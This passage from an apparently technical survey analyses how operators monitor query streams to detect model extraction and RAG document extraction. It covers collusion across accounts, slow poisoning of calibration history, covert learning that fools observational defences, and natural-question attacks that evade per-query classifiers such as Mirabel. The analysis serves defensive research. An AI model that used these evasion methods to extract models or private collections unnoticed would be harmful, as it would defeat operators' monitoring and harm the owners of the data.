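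Higher criticism, the statistic in Donoho and Jin's title, doesn't require knowing ε and μ in advance, as the likelihood-ratio test does. The name comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. The statistic is computed by making this comparison at every significance level and taking the largest surplus over chance. Donoho and Jin proved that it succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does.

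That surplus is often easiest to detect at scores well above the typical colluder's. In the example, the best score to check is about 3.8, twice the colluders' mean, where the operator should expect six ordinary accounts and one or two colluders. With so few accounts, even the best test would often miss a campaign right at the boundary.

The problem doesn't require normal distributions. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) states it for any two distributions, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) recovers the same boundary as a special case of a broader theory.

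More queries from each account would help the operator by raising every colluder's score, but adding more accounts wouldn't help. Each of 50 colluders could send 70 queries before reaching the boundary if they hid among 100,000 accounts, and about 158 if they hid among 10 million.

### When ordinary users act together

Scoring accounts separately ignores the similarities between colluding accounts. Khilar analyses the case where someone divides a concentrated set of queries at random among K accounts. Each account keeps only about 1/K of the excess concentration, and the correlation between any two accounts is similarly weak. But adding up the correlations across the many pairs recovers the original signal, so a test on groups of accounts can find a campaign that scoring each account separately would miss.

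Ordinary users form groups too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send templated prompts from several accounts. Suppose a detector scores groups of accounts and raises an alarm when the week's highest score passes a threshold. Khilar defines the benign-coordination barrier as the lowest threshold that no ordinary group exceeds in at least a share 1 − α of weeks. The detector can catch only campaigns that score above the barrier.

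Khilar concedes that this nearly restates what a threshold is, but it is useful because an operator can measure the barrier without having seen a campaign. The barrier can be high. In a simulation of attacks on an image classifier, campaigns were 26 to 30 times as concentrated as independent queries would be, while ordinary clusters of ten accounts were 83 to 159 times as concentrated. One such cluster in each window of traffic was enough to eliminate the power of tests based on concentration.

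A better score can lower the barrier relative to the campaign, but not if some ordinary group behaves exactly as the campaign does. Suppose such a group appears in a campaign-free week with probability π. Its queries have the same joint distribution as the colluders' queries, and they are independent of everyone else's traffic that week. A week with the campaign then has the same distribution as a campaign-free week in which the group appears, so any test raises the alarm equally often in both. That frequency is the test's power. Campaign-free weeks containing the group therefore contribute π × power to the false-alarm rate, which can't exceed α, so

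power ≤ α/π.

If α is 1% and a matching group appears in 5% of weeks, no test can have more than 20% power. An operator who wanted 90% power would have to accept false alarms in at least 4.5% of weeks.

An exact match is a strong condition, but the bound weakens gradually as the match worsens. If the total variation distance between a week with the campaign and a week with the group is η, the bound becomes power ≤ α/π + η. A distance of 10 percentage points would raise the maximum power from 20% to 30%. Campaigns that forward real customers' requests may come close to an exact match, but Khilar didn't simulate one and points out that mixing many people's sessions in one account could reveal the campaign.

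Observing for more weeks helps if ordinary groups come and go while the campaign persists. If a matching group appears independently in 5% of weeks, it appears two weeks running only 0.25% of the time, and for a two-week record the bound no longer limits power at α = 1%. But if a company runs the same evaluation scripts every week, its π stays the same however long the operator watches.

The number of ordinary groups matters as well as their resemblance to the campaign. Khilar models a week with a random number of ordinary groups, averaging ν, whose scores are drawn independently from one distribution. To keep the false-alarm rate at α, the threshold must be set so that each ordinary group has about an α/ν chance of exceeding it. At α = 1%, a campaign would have to outscore 99% of ordinary groups if there were one a week on average, and 99.95% if there were 20. On real chat traffic, however,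 the threshold for Khilar's main score stayed roughly flat as the population grew, which contradicts this model. A larger service may have a higher threshold, but the model doesn't reliably predict how much higher.

A careful extractor can also make each colluding account pose as a particular type of ordinary user. Suppose a share q of ordinary accounts work mainly on the topic the extractor wants, and the colluders' queries follow the same distribution as theirs. Even an operator who can recognise the type of every account then has only one piece of evidence, which is that there are slightly too many accounts of that type. Among A accounts, the ordinary count has a standard deviation of √(Aq(1−q)), and K colluders raise it by K(1−q) on average. The relative entropy is about K²(1−q)/(2Aq) per week. Setting w weeks of it equal to ln(1/α) gives the number of accounts at which detection becomes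 likely:

K* ≈ √(2Aq·ln(1/α) / (w(1−q))).

In the chat log that Khilar studied, q was 0.25%. With 100,000 accounts, twelve weeks and α = 1%, K* is about 14. The ordinary weekly count would be about 250, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 14 extra accounts would add less than one standard deviation. More colluders can hide in a more popular topic, about 64 if q is 5%. Because K* grows with the square root of the number of accounts, only ten times as many colluders could hide in a service 100 times as large.

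That square root depends on users choosing their topics independently. If q rises and falls by a tenth from week to week, the count moves by 25 accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts and by 2,500 on one with 10 million. The number of colluders who can go unnoticed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and longer monitoring helps only to the extent that the swings average out.

### Learning what is ordinary

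These calculations all treat ordinary behaviour as known, but an operator has to estimate it from a calibration history, the past traffic used to set the threshold. If the monitor gives each week one score, setting a threshold for α = 1% takes about 100 past weeks, because the 99th percentile can't be estimated reliably from fewer. Splitting each week into many windows adds less information than the number of windows suggests, because the same deadlines and news events affect all the windows in a week. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows, which would put its false-alarm rate below about 0.3% if the windows were independent. However, they came from only 24 weeks, and treating each week as one observation raises that upper limit to about 12%.

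A longer history reduces this uncertainty only if ordinary use stays the same, but ordinary use changes. Khilar set thresholds on early weeks, aiming for false alarms in one week in a hundred, but they raised false alarms in about one in eight later weeks. Shuffling past queries among accounts could produce any amount of artificial history, but it would break up the ordinary groups and make the barrier look lower than it is.

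The history may also include the extractor's own queries. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector of unusual traffic on backbone networks that learned its model of normal behaviour from past traffic. An attacker could manipulate that traffic in advance, and the three schemes the researchers tested substantially improved the attacker's chances of evading detection later.

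For a threshold based on past scores, the damage follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share f of the history contains the campaign, and its scores there follow the same distribution as its scores now. The operator, believing the whole history to be ordinary, sets the threshold so that a share α of past scores exceed it. Past campaign scores above the threshold make up f × power of the history, and that can't exceed α. So

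power ≤ α/f,

which is the bound for a matching ordinary group with f in place of π. If campaign traffic fills 5% of the history, a test that aims for a 1% false-alarm rate can have at most 20% power. Doubling the length of the history changes nothing if the campaign fills 5% of the new part too.

A campaign that began at full strength would probably trigger an alarm before it filled much of the history, and the operator could discard those weeks. If a campaign grows slowly, its scores stay under the current threshold and are recorded as ordinary, which raises the next threshold. It also shifts the operator's estimate of which topics are normal, so the same queries later look less unusual. On real traffic, slow growth cut the detection rate of Khilar's most robust detector from 98% to 32%.

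A detector that adapts to honest change is easier to mislead in this way. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on such attacks for detectors that compare each new item with an average of past ones. One such detector might accept any item within a distance R of its average and then update the average. If it weights its whole history equally, the nth item moves the average by at most R/n. To move the average by 10R, an attacker who supplied every new item would need about 22,000 times as many items as the history began with. If the detector instead always gives the newest item a weight of 1/1,000 so that it can follow changing use, 10,000 items are enough. Honest traffic pulls the average back, so an attacker who controls only part of the traffic needs longer and may never get that far.

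Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of the calibration history beside the one that updates. An extraction campaign that started later can't contaminate the frozen copy, but the copy becomes less accurate as honest use changes. The operator also has to know that nobody was extracting while the frozen copy was being recorded, and collecting more traffic can't establish that.

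## Limits that rest on computational hardness

The earlier sections' limits on a monitor's power apply to every possible test, however long it takes to run. A real monitor has limited time, which can restrict it further. Two query distributions may be almost perfectly separable with unlimited time, even though no test that runs in a practical time does better than guessing. Encryption relies on the same gap, because only someone who can find the key can distinguish an encrypted message from random noise.

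Computational hardness gives an extractor a second way to hide. Unlike in law matching, the extractor's queries can follow a very different distribution from ordinary ones, as long as the difference takes too long to find. The theorems about this method apply only to models, and only to some kinds of model.

### Differences that no fast test can find

Take two families of distributions, X_n and Y_n, where n is the length of the objects they produce. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n), the gap

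|Pr[D(X_n) = 1] − Pr[D(Y_n) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. Without the time limit, the largest possible gap is the total variation distance. If X_n produces ordinary records and Y_n an extractor's, every efficient test therefore has power of at most α plus a negligible amount, even when the total variation distance is close to 1.

The Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem provides such pairs. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number are ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose ordinary queries are strings of 501 random bits. An extractor's queries look the same, except that the last bit is the parity of a secret subset of the other 500, flipped with probability 1/8. An operator who knew the subset could check the last bit of every query, gain about 0.32 nats each time and raise an alarm at α = 1% after about 15 queries.

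An operator who doesn't know the subset still receives plenty of evidence. After 1,500 queries, the relative entropy between the two kinds of record is at least 128 nats, while an alarm needs only 4.6. But computing the likelihood ratio directly requires averaging over all 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) possible subsets.

The flipped bits make the problem hard. Without them, each query would give a linear equation about the secret subset, and Gaussian elimination would solve the system after slightly more than 500 queries. But elimination works by adding equations together, which also combines their errors. A sum of ten equations is wrong 47% of the time, nearly as often as a random guess.

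The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell noisy parities from random bits. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) states it with an explicit time limit, under which a test that runs for T steps can have a gap of at most 1/T. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. For the low-noise version of LPN, the paper reports that the best attacks known in 2021 gained nothing asymptotically from more samples. If that remains true, an operator can't make up for a lack of computing power by recording more traffic.

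### Learning in full view

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) pointed out that model extraction is a form of learning with membership queries, in which a learner chooses inputs and receives an unknown function's value at each. Canetti and Karchmer added an observer who sees every query and answer. In their example, a biologist named Alice wants to be the only person who learns anything from her laboratory experiments, which are all public. As far as they knew, no existing membership-query algorithm met Alice's need, because an onlooker could learn the function from the same queries and answers.

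A covert learning algorithm has to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best one in the class it chose to search.
- Privacy: an efficient simulator can produce a record of queries and answers that is computationally indistinguishable from the real one. The simulator gets random examples of the function and the number of queries, but it can't choose any inputs and doesn't know which class the learner is searching.

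The simulator exists only in the proof. If it can produce a convincing record from random examples, then an efficient observer could work out from random examples anything it can work out from the real record.

Privacy is meaningful only when random examples aren't enough to learn the function efficiently. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) observe in *Covert Quantum Learning* that otherwise the learner could send random queries and satisfy the definition trivially. Any interesting result of this kind therefore has to assume that some learning problem is hard.

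Canetti and Karchmer's simplest construction learns noisy parities. The service holds an n-bit secret k, which marks some positions in the input. It answers each query with the parity of the bits at those positions, but is wrong with probability 1/√n. A learner who can choose inputs could find k by testing one position at a time, but those queries would be conspicuous because each contains a single 1. The covert learner makes each query look random by adding a mask built from learning parity with noise (LPN) samples whose secret only the learner knows. Because parity is linear, the answer to a masked query is the answer the learner wants plus a contribution from the mask, which the learner can mostly cancel.

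The simulator for this construction outputs random strings paired with random bits. The proof turns the real record into the simulated one in two steps:

1. It replaces the masked queries with truly random ones and keeps the service's answers to them. A monitor that noticed the change would be telling LPN samples from random bits, which the assumption rules out.
2. It replaces the answers with random bits. Random queries with noisy parity answers are themselves LPN samples, with the service's k as the secret, so a monitor that noticed this change would break the same assumption.

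Concealing extraction requires many more queries. With n = 10,000, the service gives wrong answers 1% of the time, and an undisguised learner could recover all of k with 99% confidence from about 70,000 queries. In the covert construction, noise remains after the learner cancels the mask, so each answer is right only about 50.9% of the time. A majority vote can still recover k, but it takes about 1.4 billion queries, some 20,000 times as many. The definition does not hide this volume, because the simulator receives the number of queries as an input. A limit on queries per account could stop such a learner without detecting anything odd about the queries themselves, at least until the learner opened more accounts.

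Noisy parities are of little commercial interest, but Canetti and Karchmer's second construction covers polynomial-size decision trees, which are widely used. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a sequence of yes-or-no tests to its features. Any function with two possible outputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities. The covert learner uses masked queries to find the parities that have large weights and involve few inputs, then combines them into a hypothesis that performs almost as well as the best tree.

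This construction needs LPN to be subexponentially hard. For secrets of length λ, any attack must take more than 2^(c√λ) steps for every constant c, once λ is large enough. It needs this stronger assumption because the masks' secrets contain only about (log n)² bits of randomness. Setting λ = (log n)² turns the bound into n^c, which proves only that the monitor's task takes more than polynomial time. An operator with a large computer might still complete the task for an input of moderate size.

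### Serving clients and stopping extractors

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) uses covert learning to prove a theorem about monitors. An observational defence tries to detect model extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries, so it is a form of passive monitoring. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

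A service can easily be sound by refusing everybody, or complete by refusing nobody. Karchmer also shows how a defence with both properties could give provable security. If learning the model from random examples is hard on average, a monitor that allows only queries resembling random examples would seem to prevent an extractor from learning the model.

Covert learning invalidates that reasoning because its queries resemble random examples, but the learner gains much more information from them. Karchmer proves that, if the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence with "a basic form of completeness" can be sound for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees.

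Suppose the defence serves clients whose queries are random examples and wrongly stops them with probability α. The covert learner's record is computationally indistinguishable from theirs, so an efficient defence stops the covert learner with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. The learner therefore usually finishes and, by the completeness of covert learning, obtains an accurate copy. A defence that did much better could be used to solve LPN efficiently.

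Karchmer's attacks don't depend on how the defence works. Their queries don't depend on earlier answers either, so an operator who looks for signs that each query follows from the last answer will find none. In the noisy-parity and decision-tree constructions, the learner could prepare all its queries in advance.

### Ordinary users rarely send random strings

The theorem depends on which clients the operator must serve. In Canetti and Karchmer's constructions, the covert queries look like uniformly random inputs, in which every feature is an independent coin toss. A lender's scoring model receives very different inputs, because real applicants' ages, incomes and debts are related. A very simple test would flag an application from a teenager with forty years of employment. An operator who serves only realistic applicants can reject such queries without contradicting the theorem.

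Karchmer partly answers this objection by extending covert learning to "concise" product distributions, under which features can have unequal frequencies but must still be independent. The extension applies to a much smaller class of functions, those that depend on only about log n of their n inputs. It does not cover correlated features, which nearly all real data have.

Decision trees are also very different from the language models behind most current services. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every polynomial-size tree, but a particular model might still be defensible, and a monitor without provable soundness may catch every extractor who doesn't use covert learning. The theory has been slow to extend to wider classes. Anand and colleagues, who include Karchmer, write that covert learning "has not seen much progress in terms of new algorithms", and suggest that the strict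 definition and the need for computational assumptions may explain this.

They also describe a variant that needs no such assumption. The learner spreads its queries over several interfaces to the same function, and privacy holds even against an observer who sees all but one of them. This might apply to a model that several hosts offer without sharing their logs, but the guarantee does not cover an operator who sees every interface.

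### Defences that change the answers

Karchmer's theorem is about observational defences, which can cut off a client they catch but otherwise leave answers unchanged, so it doesn't apply to an operator who alters answers. Canetti and Karchmer study an intermediary who falsifies answers in a separate version of their model, called covert verifiable learning. The learner holds some examples known to be correct and mixes test queries with learning queries. An efficient intermediary can't tell the two kinds of query apart, so it can't falsify the answers to only one kind. The learner then either gets a good hypothesis or detects the false answers and rejects the whole exchange.

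A rejection protects Alice from a false conclusion. An operator defending a model would count it as a success because the extractor fails to copy the model. But an operator who can't recognise the extractor has to falsify the answers it gives honest users too.

In the noisy-parity construction, a service can hinder covert extraction by falsifying a small share of its answers. The covert learner combines about √n answers to cancel one mask, and any errors in them accumulate. With n = 10,000, flipping a further 5% of answers at random would multiply the number of queries it needs by about 1.7 billion, whereas an undisguised learner would only have to ask each question about 15 times instead of seven. Noise that an undisguised learner can average away may therefore stop a covert one, although honest users would also get one more wrong answer in twenty. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning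 and Model Extraction* (2018) suggests that a service might also have to give up some accuracy to defend against ordinary extraction.

Hardness assumptions can also favour the defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study inputs designed to make a model fail. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks on which a defender can succeed by doing extra computation after seeing the input, but no defender with the same training budget can succeed using a model fixed in advance. Their theorem does not directly apply to extraction, but it is a reason not to assume that an impossibility proof for one kind of defence covers a defender with more freedom to act.

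### Document collections

Canetti and Karchmer, Karchmer alone, and Anand and colleagues don't give an equivalent theorem for retrieval, and their methods don't transfer easily. The masks work because a parity function's answers add up in a predictable way. If someone mixes a question with random material, a retriever returns passages close to the mixture, and the sender can't subtract the random part to get the passages for the original question. A string of random characters would also stand out among questions about university policy.

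A deeper obstacle is that the extractor wants the retrieved text itself. In covert learning, the answers mean little to an observer who lacks the learner's secret. But a retrieval log lists the passages each query fetched, so if an account has received 60% of a collection, the operator can easily calculate that share from the log. No hardness assumption can hide it. The share doesn't reveal why the account wanted the passages, but that difficulty isn't computational.

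Private information retrieval, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets a client fetch an item without revealing which one. It works only if the server runs the protocol, and an operator worried about extraction has no reason to offer it. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) proves a result more closely related to extraction, that checking whether someone has validly extracted training data from a model is computationally hard in general if cryptography is possible at all. This result is about the output of an attack, not the queries, and an operator who has the original documents can usually compare the texts.

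Computation could still limit a retrieval monitor when the extractor uses many accounts. Among 100,000 accounts there are about 3 × 10^185 possible groups of 50, far too many to score one at a time. Khilar's test on groups finds suspicious ones without listing them all, so the number of groups doesn't by itself make the search hard. But a campaign that an unlimited search would expose may escape every search an operator has the computing power to run. For document collections, this is still a conjecture.

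## Experiments on retrieval systems with per-query detectors

The simplest monitor for a document collection judges each query without considering the account's earlier ones. Researchers have tested two kinds on working RAG systems. One uses a language model to assess whether a query looks malicious, and the other measures how closely the query matches a stored document. Both can catch crude attacks but do much worse when the attacker asks ordinary-looking questions. Researchers often report little about how many honest users the detectors would flag.

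### Blocking by inferred intent

Qi and colleagues ran six extraction attacks against four defences on collections of medical questions, corporate emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. The collections ranged from about 1,300 to 517,000 items. Five attacks tell the model to reproduce the retrieved text. The sixth, from *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), uses questions that a curious user might ask. Only one defence examines the query alone. It is the language-model classifier described earlier, which Qi and colleagues call Query Block, and the service refuses any query it labels malicious before retrieving anything. The other three change what the service retrieves or returns.

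Query Block stopped most queries from the five explicit attacks and did nothing against the sixth. Qi and colleagues show these results in a chart, averaged over the four collections, but don't give exact rates.

The classifier's success against explicit attacks shows only that it recognised one way of asking for a copy. All five attacks used the same instruction, because Qi and colleagues wanted to compare how well the attacks explored a collection and kept everything else fixed. They also don't report how often the classifier refused ordinary questions, and a filter that refused every query would have appeared even more effective in their chart.

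Explicit attacks can also succeed despite moderation. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Gürsoy and colleagues, 2026) reports extraction rates of 50.7% to 96.3% on the four defended systems where its attack did best. The defence moderated both queries and answers.

Wang, Qu and colleagues tested their own attack against a defence that combined an intent classifier, a keyword filter and a protective instruction to the model. On the medical collection, 88% of the passages their queries retrieved were new to the attacker, compared with 87% without the defence. Two explicit attacks recovered nothing from any collection under the same defence.

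That 88% measures how efficiently the queries returned new passages, not how much of the collection the attacker obtained. The medical collection has about 112,000 records. If each query returned four passages and 88% of them were always new, copying the whole collection would take about 32,000 queries. In practice it would take more, because new passages become harder to find as fewer remain. A per-query filter would check each of those queries without taking the earlier ones into account.

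The attack also did less well when other researchers tested it. Qi and colleagues found that, on average across their four collections, only 24.5% of the passages it retrieved were new. The share rose to 35.5% when they made each query differ more from the attack's earlier ones. That change needn't make any single query more suspicious, but it makes the stream of queries less like ordinary use, in which people keep returning to the same subjects.

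### Classifiers and natural questions about one document

Per-query detectors have their lowest error rates in tests of membership inference, in which the attacker already has a copy of the document in question. *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng et al., 2025) introduced an "interrogation attack" that poses about 30 natural questions per document. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park et al., 2025) tested a classifier based on GPT-4o on that attack's queries, using three public collections of medical and scientific documents: NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID.

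The classifier flagged 0.6% of the interrogation queries on NFCorpus, 1.6% on SCIDOCS and none on TREC-COVID. The accuracy and precision that Choi and colleagues report imply that it also flagged about 8% of ordinary queries on NFCorpus and 5% on SCIDOCS. Flagging 8% of NFCorpus queries at random would have caught more of the interrogation queries. The same classifier caught at least 96% of the queries from two cruder attacks, which quote the target document at length.

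In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller OpenAI model, and added their own attack, which asks five natural questions per document. In the attack's best result, a document from the collection outscored an absent one 99.1% of the time. The classifier flagged 6% of this attack's queries and 3% of ordinary queries on NFCorpus, 26% and 15% on SCIDOCS, and 6% and 8% on TREC-COVID. The higher detection rate on SCIDOCS came with a higher false-alarm rate, and on TREC-COVID the classifier again flagged ordinary queries slightly more often than attack queries.

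A current model might do better than either of these, but the wording of the two natural-question attacks has few signs that any classifier could detect.

### Comparing the query with the collection

Choi and colleagues' own detector, Mirabel, ignores the wording and asks whether the query is suspiciously close to one particular document. It works in four steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the query and each of the n documents in the collection.
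2. It sets the highest similarity aside and calculates the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the rest.
3. It estimates how high the top similarity would be if it were merely the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
4. It flags the query if the actual top similarity exceeds a threshold τ, and names the matching document as the likely target.

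The third step uses the Gumbel distribution, which approximates the largest of many independent draws from a normal distribution. It gives the threshold

τ = μ + σ·(√(2 ln n) + c/√(2 ln n)), with c = −ln(−ln(1−ρ)).

Here ρ is the intended false-alarm rate, which Choi and colleagues set to 5%, making c about 2.97. For a collection of 2,500 documents, roughly the size of their NFCorpus test, the top match has to lie 4.7 standard deviations above the mean to trigger the alarm. Each query gets its own threshold, so a query that resembles everything in the collection doesn't trigger the alarm just because its scores are high. An exhaustive search already computes all these similarities, so the test adds almost no computation.

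As explained earlier, retrieval results can't add evidence beyond what the query and the collection together provide. But the GPT-4o classifier received only the query. Mirabel also uses the collection, so it can separate two equally natural questions when one closely matches a stored document and the other matches nothing. It is designed to let through an attacker's questions about absent documents, since there is no stored document to protect.

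With this extra information, Mirabel flagged about 89% of interrogation queries on NFCorpus and SCIDOCS and 62% on TREC-COVID, where the classifier had caught almost none. It also caught at least 94% of the queries from the two attacks that quote the document.

Mirabel's weakness is false alarms. Choi and colleagues' figures imply that it flagged about 25% of ordinary queries on NFCorpus and 26% on SCIDOCS, five times the intended rate. The gap between theory and practice is even wider, because the formula for τ omits a correction that shrinks very slowly as the collection grows. If similarities were independent normal draws, the threshold would flag only about 0.3% of ordinary queries in a collection of 2,500 documents.

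Choi and colleagues used a standard test to check whether the scores for ordinary queries were normally distributed, and found no reason to reject that assumption. But the test assesses the overall shape of the distribution, while the alarm depends on a single extreme score. Developers train retrievers to give the right document an unusually high score, so an ordinary question with a good answer in the collection should often produce an outlier. Mirabel raised no false alarms on TREC-COVID, but Choi and colleagues had only 50 ordinary queries there, so the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

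The experiments also used equal numbers of attacking and ordinary queries, which inflates precision. With that split, about 80% of the flagged queries on NFCorpus came from the attacker. If one query in 1,000 came from an attacker, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.4%.

### Hiding the matched document

A 25% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a system that suspends accounts. Choi and colleagues propose a much milder response, which is to remove the matched document from the results and answer from the others. This response is active rather than passive, but its effect still depends directly on the detector's errors.

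Without the defence, the interrogation attack correctly classified documents as present or absent 84% of the time, on average across the three collections. Hiding the matched document reduced that to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. For one of the attacks that quote the document, accuracy fell from 87% to 57%.

The second attack still partly worked even where Mirabel caught all its test queries. Its accuracy on SCIDOCS was still 60%, so missed detections probably don't explain its remaining success. Closely related documents may have helped the model answer after the target document was gone, though Choi and colleagues didn't test this. On TREC-COVID, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of attack scores for present and absent documents was 0.283. With equal numbers of each, an attacker who picked the best cut-off could be right about 64% of the time, which matches the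 accuracy Choi and colleagues measured.

To measure what honest users would lose, they asked 200 questions from each of two public question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with Wikipedia passages as the collection. When the service retrieved five passages, the share of correct answers fell from 27.2% to 25.3% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on TriviaQA. The share of Natural Questions items for which the service found a passage containing the answer fell more, from 22.2% to 17.2%.

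Wikipedia is an easy collection for this test, because several passages often contain the same fact and the model may be able to answer without retrieval. In a private collection, a single document may hold the only copy of the answer. A student who asked a precise question about one university policy could trigger the alarm and get an answer based on every relevant document except that policy.

### Retesting Mirabel

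Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel on the same three collections with the same 5% setting and got much worse results. The table shows the share of queries Mirabel flagged in each set of tests. The last column covers one of the two attacks that quote the target document.

| Collection | Tested by | Ordinary queries | Interrogation queries | Queries quoting the document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
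| NFCorpus | Choi and colleagues | 25% | 90% | 100% |
| NFCorpus | Nguyen and colleagues | 60% | 73% | 45% |
| SCIDOCS | Choi and colleagues | 26% | 89% | 100% |
| SCIDOCS | Nguyen and colleagues | 88% | 99% | 59% |
| TREC-COVID | Choi and colleagues | 0% | 62% | 96% |
| TREC-COVID | Nguyen and colleagues | 52% | 40% | 47% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel against their own five-question attack and found that it flagged 74% of attack queries on NFCorpus, 99% on SCIDOCS and 45% on TREC-COVID. These rates mean little because Mirabel also raised many false alarms. It flagged nearly all queries on SCIDOCS, honest ones included, and on TREC-COVID it flagged honest queries more often than attack queries.

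Nguyen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to realistic questions. They argue that honest users also produce unusually close matches when they refine a query or ask follow-up questions, and that Mirabel had looked better on Natural Questions and TriviaQA because those questions aren't tied to particular documents. This can't be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues measured detection on the same three collections, using the queries that come with them, and got false-alarm rates of 0% to 26%.

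The embedding model is a more likely cause. Choi and colleagues used BGE-M3, while Nguyen and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2 by default, and a detector based entirely on similarity scores could behave very differently with another model. The samples may differ too. Nguyen and colleagues say they drew 1,000 ordinary queries per collection, but Choi and colleagues report only 50 for TREC-COVID, so the TREC-COVID sample may contain many repeats. Nguyen and colleagues also don't say whether all the attacking queries concerned documents in the collection. If some didn't, Mirabel should have let them through, and its detection rates would be misleadingly low, though this wouldn't affect the false alarms.

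An operator could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. In a collection of 2,500 documents, cutting ρ from 5% to 0.1% would raise it from 4.7 to 5.7 standard deviations. It would be better to ignore the Gumbel formula and set the threshold to flag 1% of past ordinary queries. Neither paper reports how many attacking queries would still exceed such a threshold. The retest therefore shows that Mirabel's recommended setting is fragile, but not that similarity scores are useless.

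It is also unclear whether Mirabel's approach carries over to extraction. Mirabel looks for queries that single out one document, but someone copying a collection can ask broader questions that match several documents moderately well. Qi and colleagues did not include Mirabel in their benchmark.

### What the claims of stealth cover

In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues ask whether benign queries could produce "an undetectable attack", but their main evidence comes from filters that check queries and answers individually. Nguyen and colleagues call their attack stealthy, but both detectors they tested evaluate one query at a time, and they leave monitoring of whole sessions to future work. The interrogation attack's low detection rates also come from classifiers that assess each question alone. These results support the claim that the attacks evade certain per-query filters, but they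 don't show that an operator who examined the whole query stream would miss them.

On NFCorpus, Choi and colleagues' version of Mirabel flagged about 90% of interrogation queries and 25% of ordinary ones. If flags on successive queries were independent, each interrogation query would supply an average of about 0.95 nats of evidence, and the attack's 30 queries would supply about 28 nats. An alarm at α = 1% needs only 4.6 nats. An operator who counted flags for each account could therefore expose this attack even with a detector that often flags ordinary queries.

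Five questions give the operator much less evidence. At the rates in Nguyen and colleagues' retest on NFCorpus, 74% against 60%, each query provides about 0.044 nats, so five provide about 0.2. Detection would take around 100 queries, enough to check about 20 documents. Someone checking one medical record could stop long before that, but someone screening a long list of records would probably be detected. Both calculations are optimistic, because an honest user who habitually asks precise questions would trigger flags repeatedly.

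Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a service could require stronger authentication when an account retrieves the same document repeatedly within a short time. This might catch membership inference, which requires repeated queries about the same target. It would be a poor test for extraction, because an efficient extractor avoids documents it already has. An operator who wants to detect both attacks would need to watch for opposite patterns.

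### Benchmark questions and real users

The ordinary queries in these experiments come from research collections that pair questions with relevant documents. Choi and colleagues used 323 queries for NFCorpus, 500 for SCIDOCS and 50 for TREC-COVID. None is linked to an account, a time or an earlier conversation. Nguyen and colleagues' point about users who refine their questions is plausible, but it can't be tested on their sample, which contains no sequences of questions from the same user.

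Real traffic is much more repetitive, as the university trace described earlier showed. The classifier would flag about 230 to 1,070 of that trace's 7,106 public requests at the false-alarm rates Nguyen and colleagues found for GPT-4.1-nano. Mirabel would flag about 1,800 at the rate Choi and colleagues found on NFCorpus, and about 4,200 at the rate in the retest.

Those totals depend on the rates carrying over to real traffic, and they could be too high or too low. Greetings, vague requests and questions about topics outside the collection would rarely match one document closely, so Mirabel might raise fewer false alarms on real traffic. Other honest habits would raise more, such as pasting a paragraph from a policy and asking what it means, which is almost exactly the kind of query that Mirabel is designed to detect.

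## Experiments with detectors that test whole query streams

A monitor that pools an account's queries, or all the queries a service receives in an hour, can use evidence that per-query detectors discard. Researchers have tested such monitors mainly on models, and all the experiments below concern model extraction. Their detection rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from where the experimenters got their ordinary and attacking queries.

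### PRADA

One early idea came from digital watermarking, the practice of hiding an ownership mark in a picture or recording. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) noticed in *Fraternal Twins* that someone trying to erase such a mark and someone trying to copy a classifier both send many queries close to a decision boundary, where the output changes. They adapted one of the monitors that watermarking researchers already had for detecting runs of such queries, and used it to protect decision trees.

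In *PRADA* (2018), which appeared at a conference the following year, Mika Juuti and colleagues proposed a monitor for neural networks that classify images. It works on one account at a time:

1. It measures the distance from each new image to the nearest image the account has already sent.
2. It discards outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the remaining distances. The test's statistic, W, is close to 1 when values follow a normal distribution.
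3. It flags the account if the distances depart too far from a normal distribution.

Ordinary images of handwritten digits and traffic signs gave distances that were close to normally distributed. The attacks of the time began with a few real images and made many slightly altered copies, so their distances clustered around a few values.

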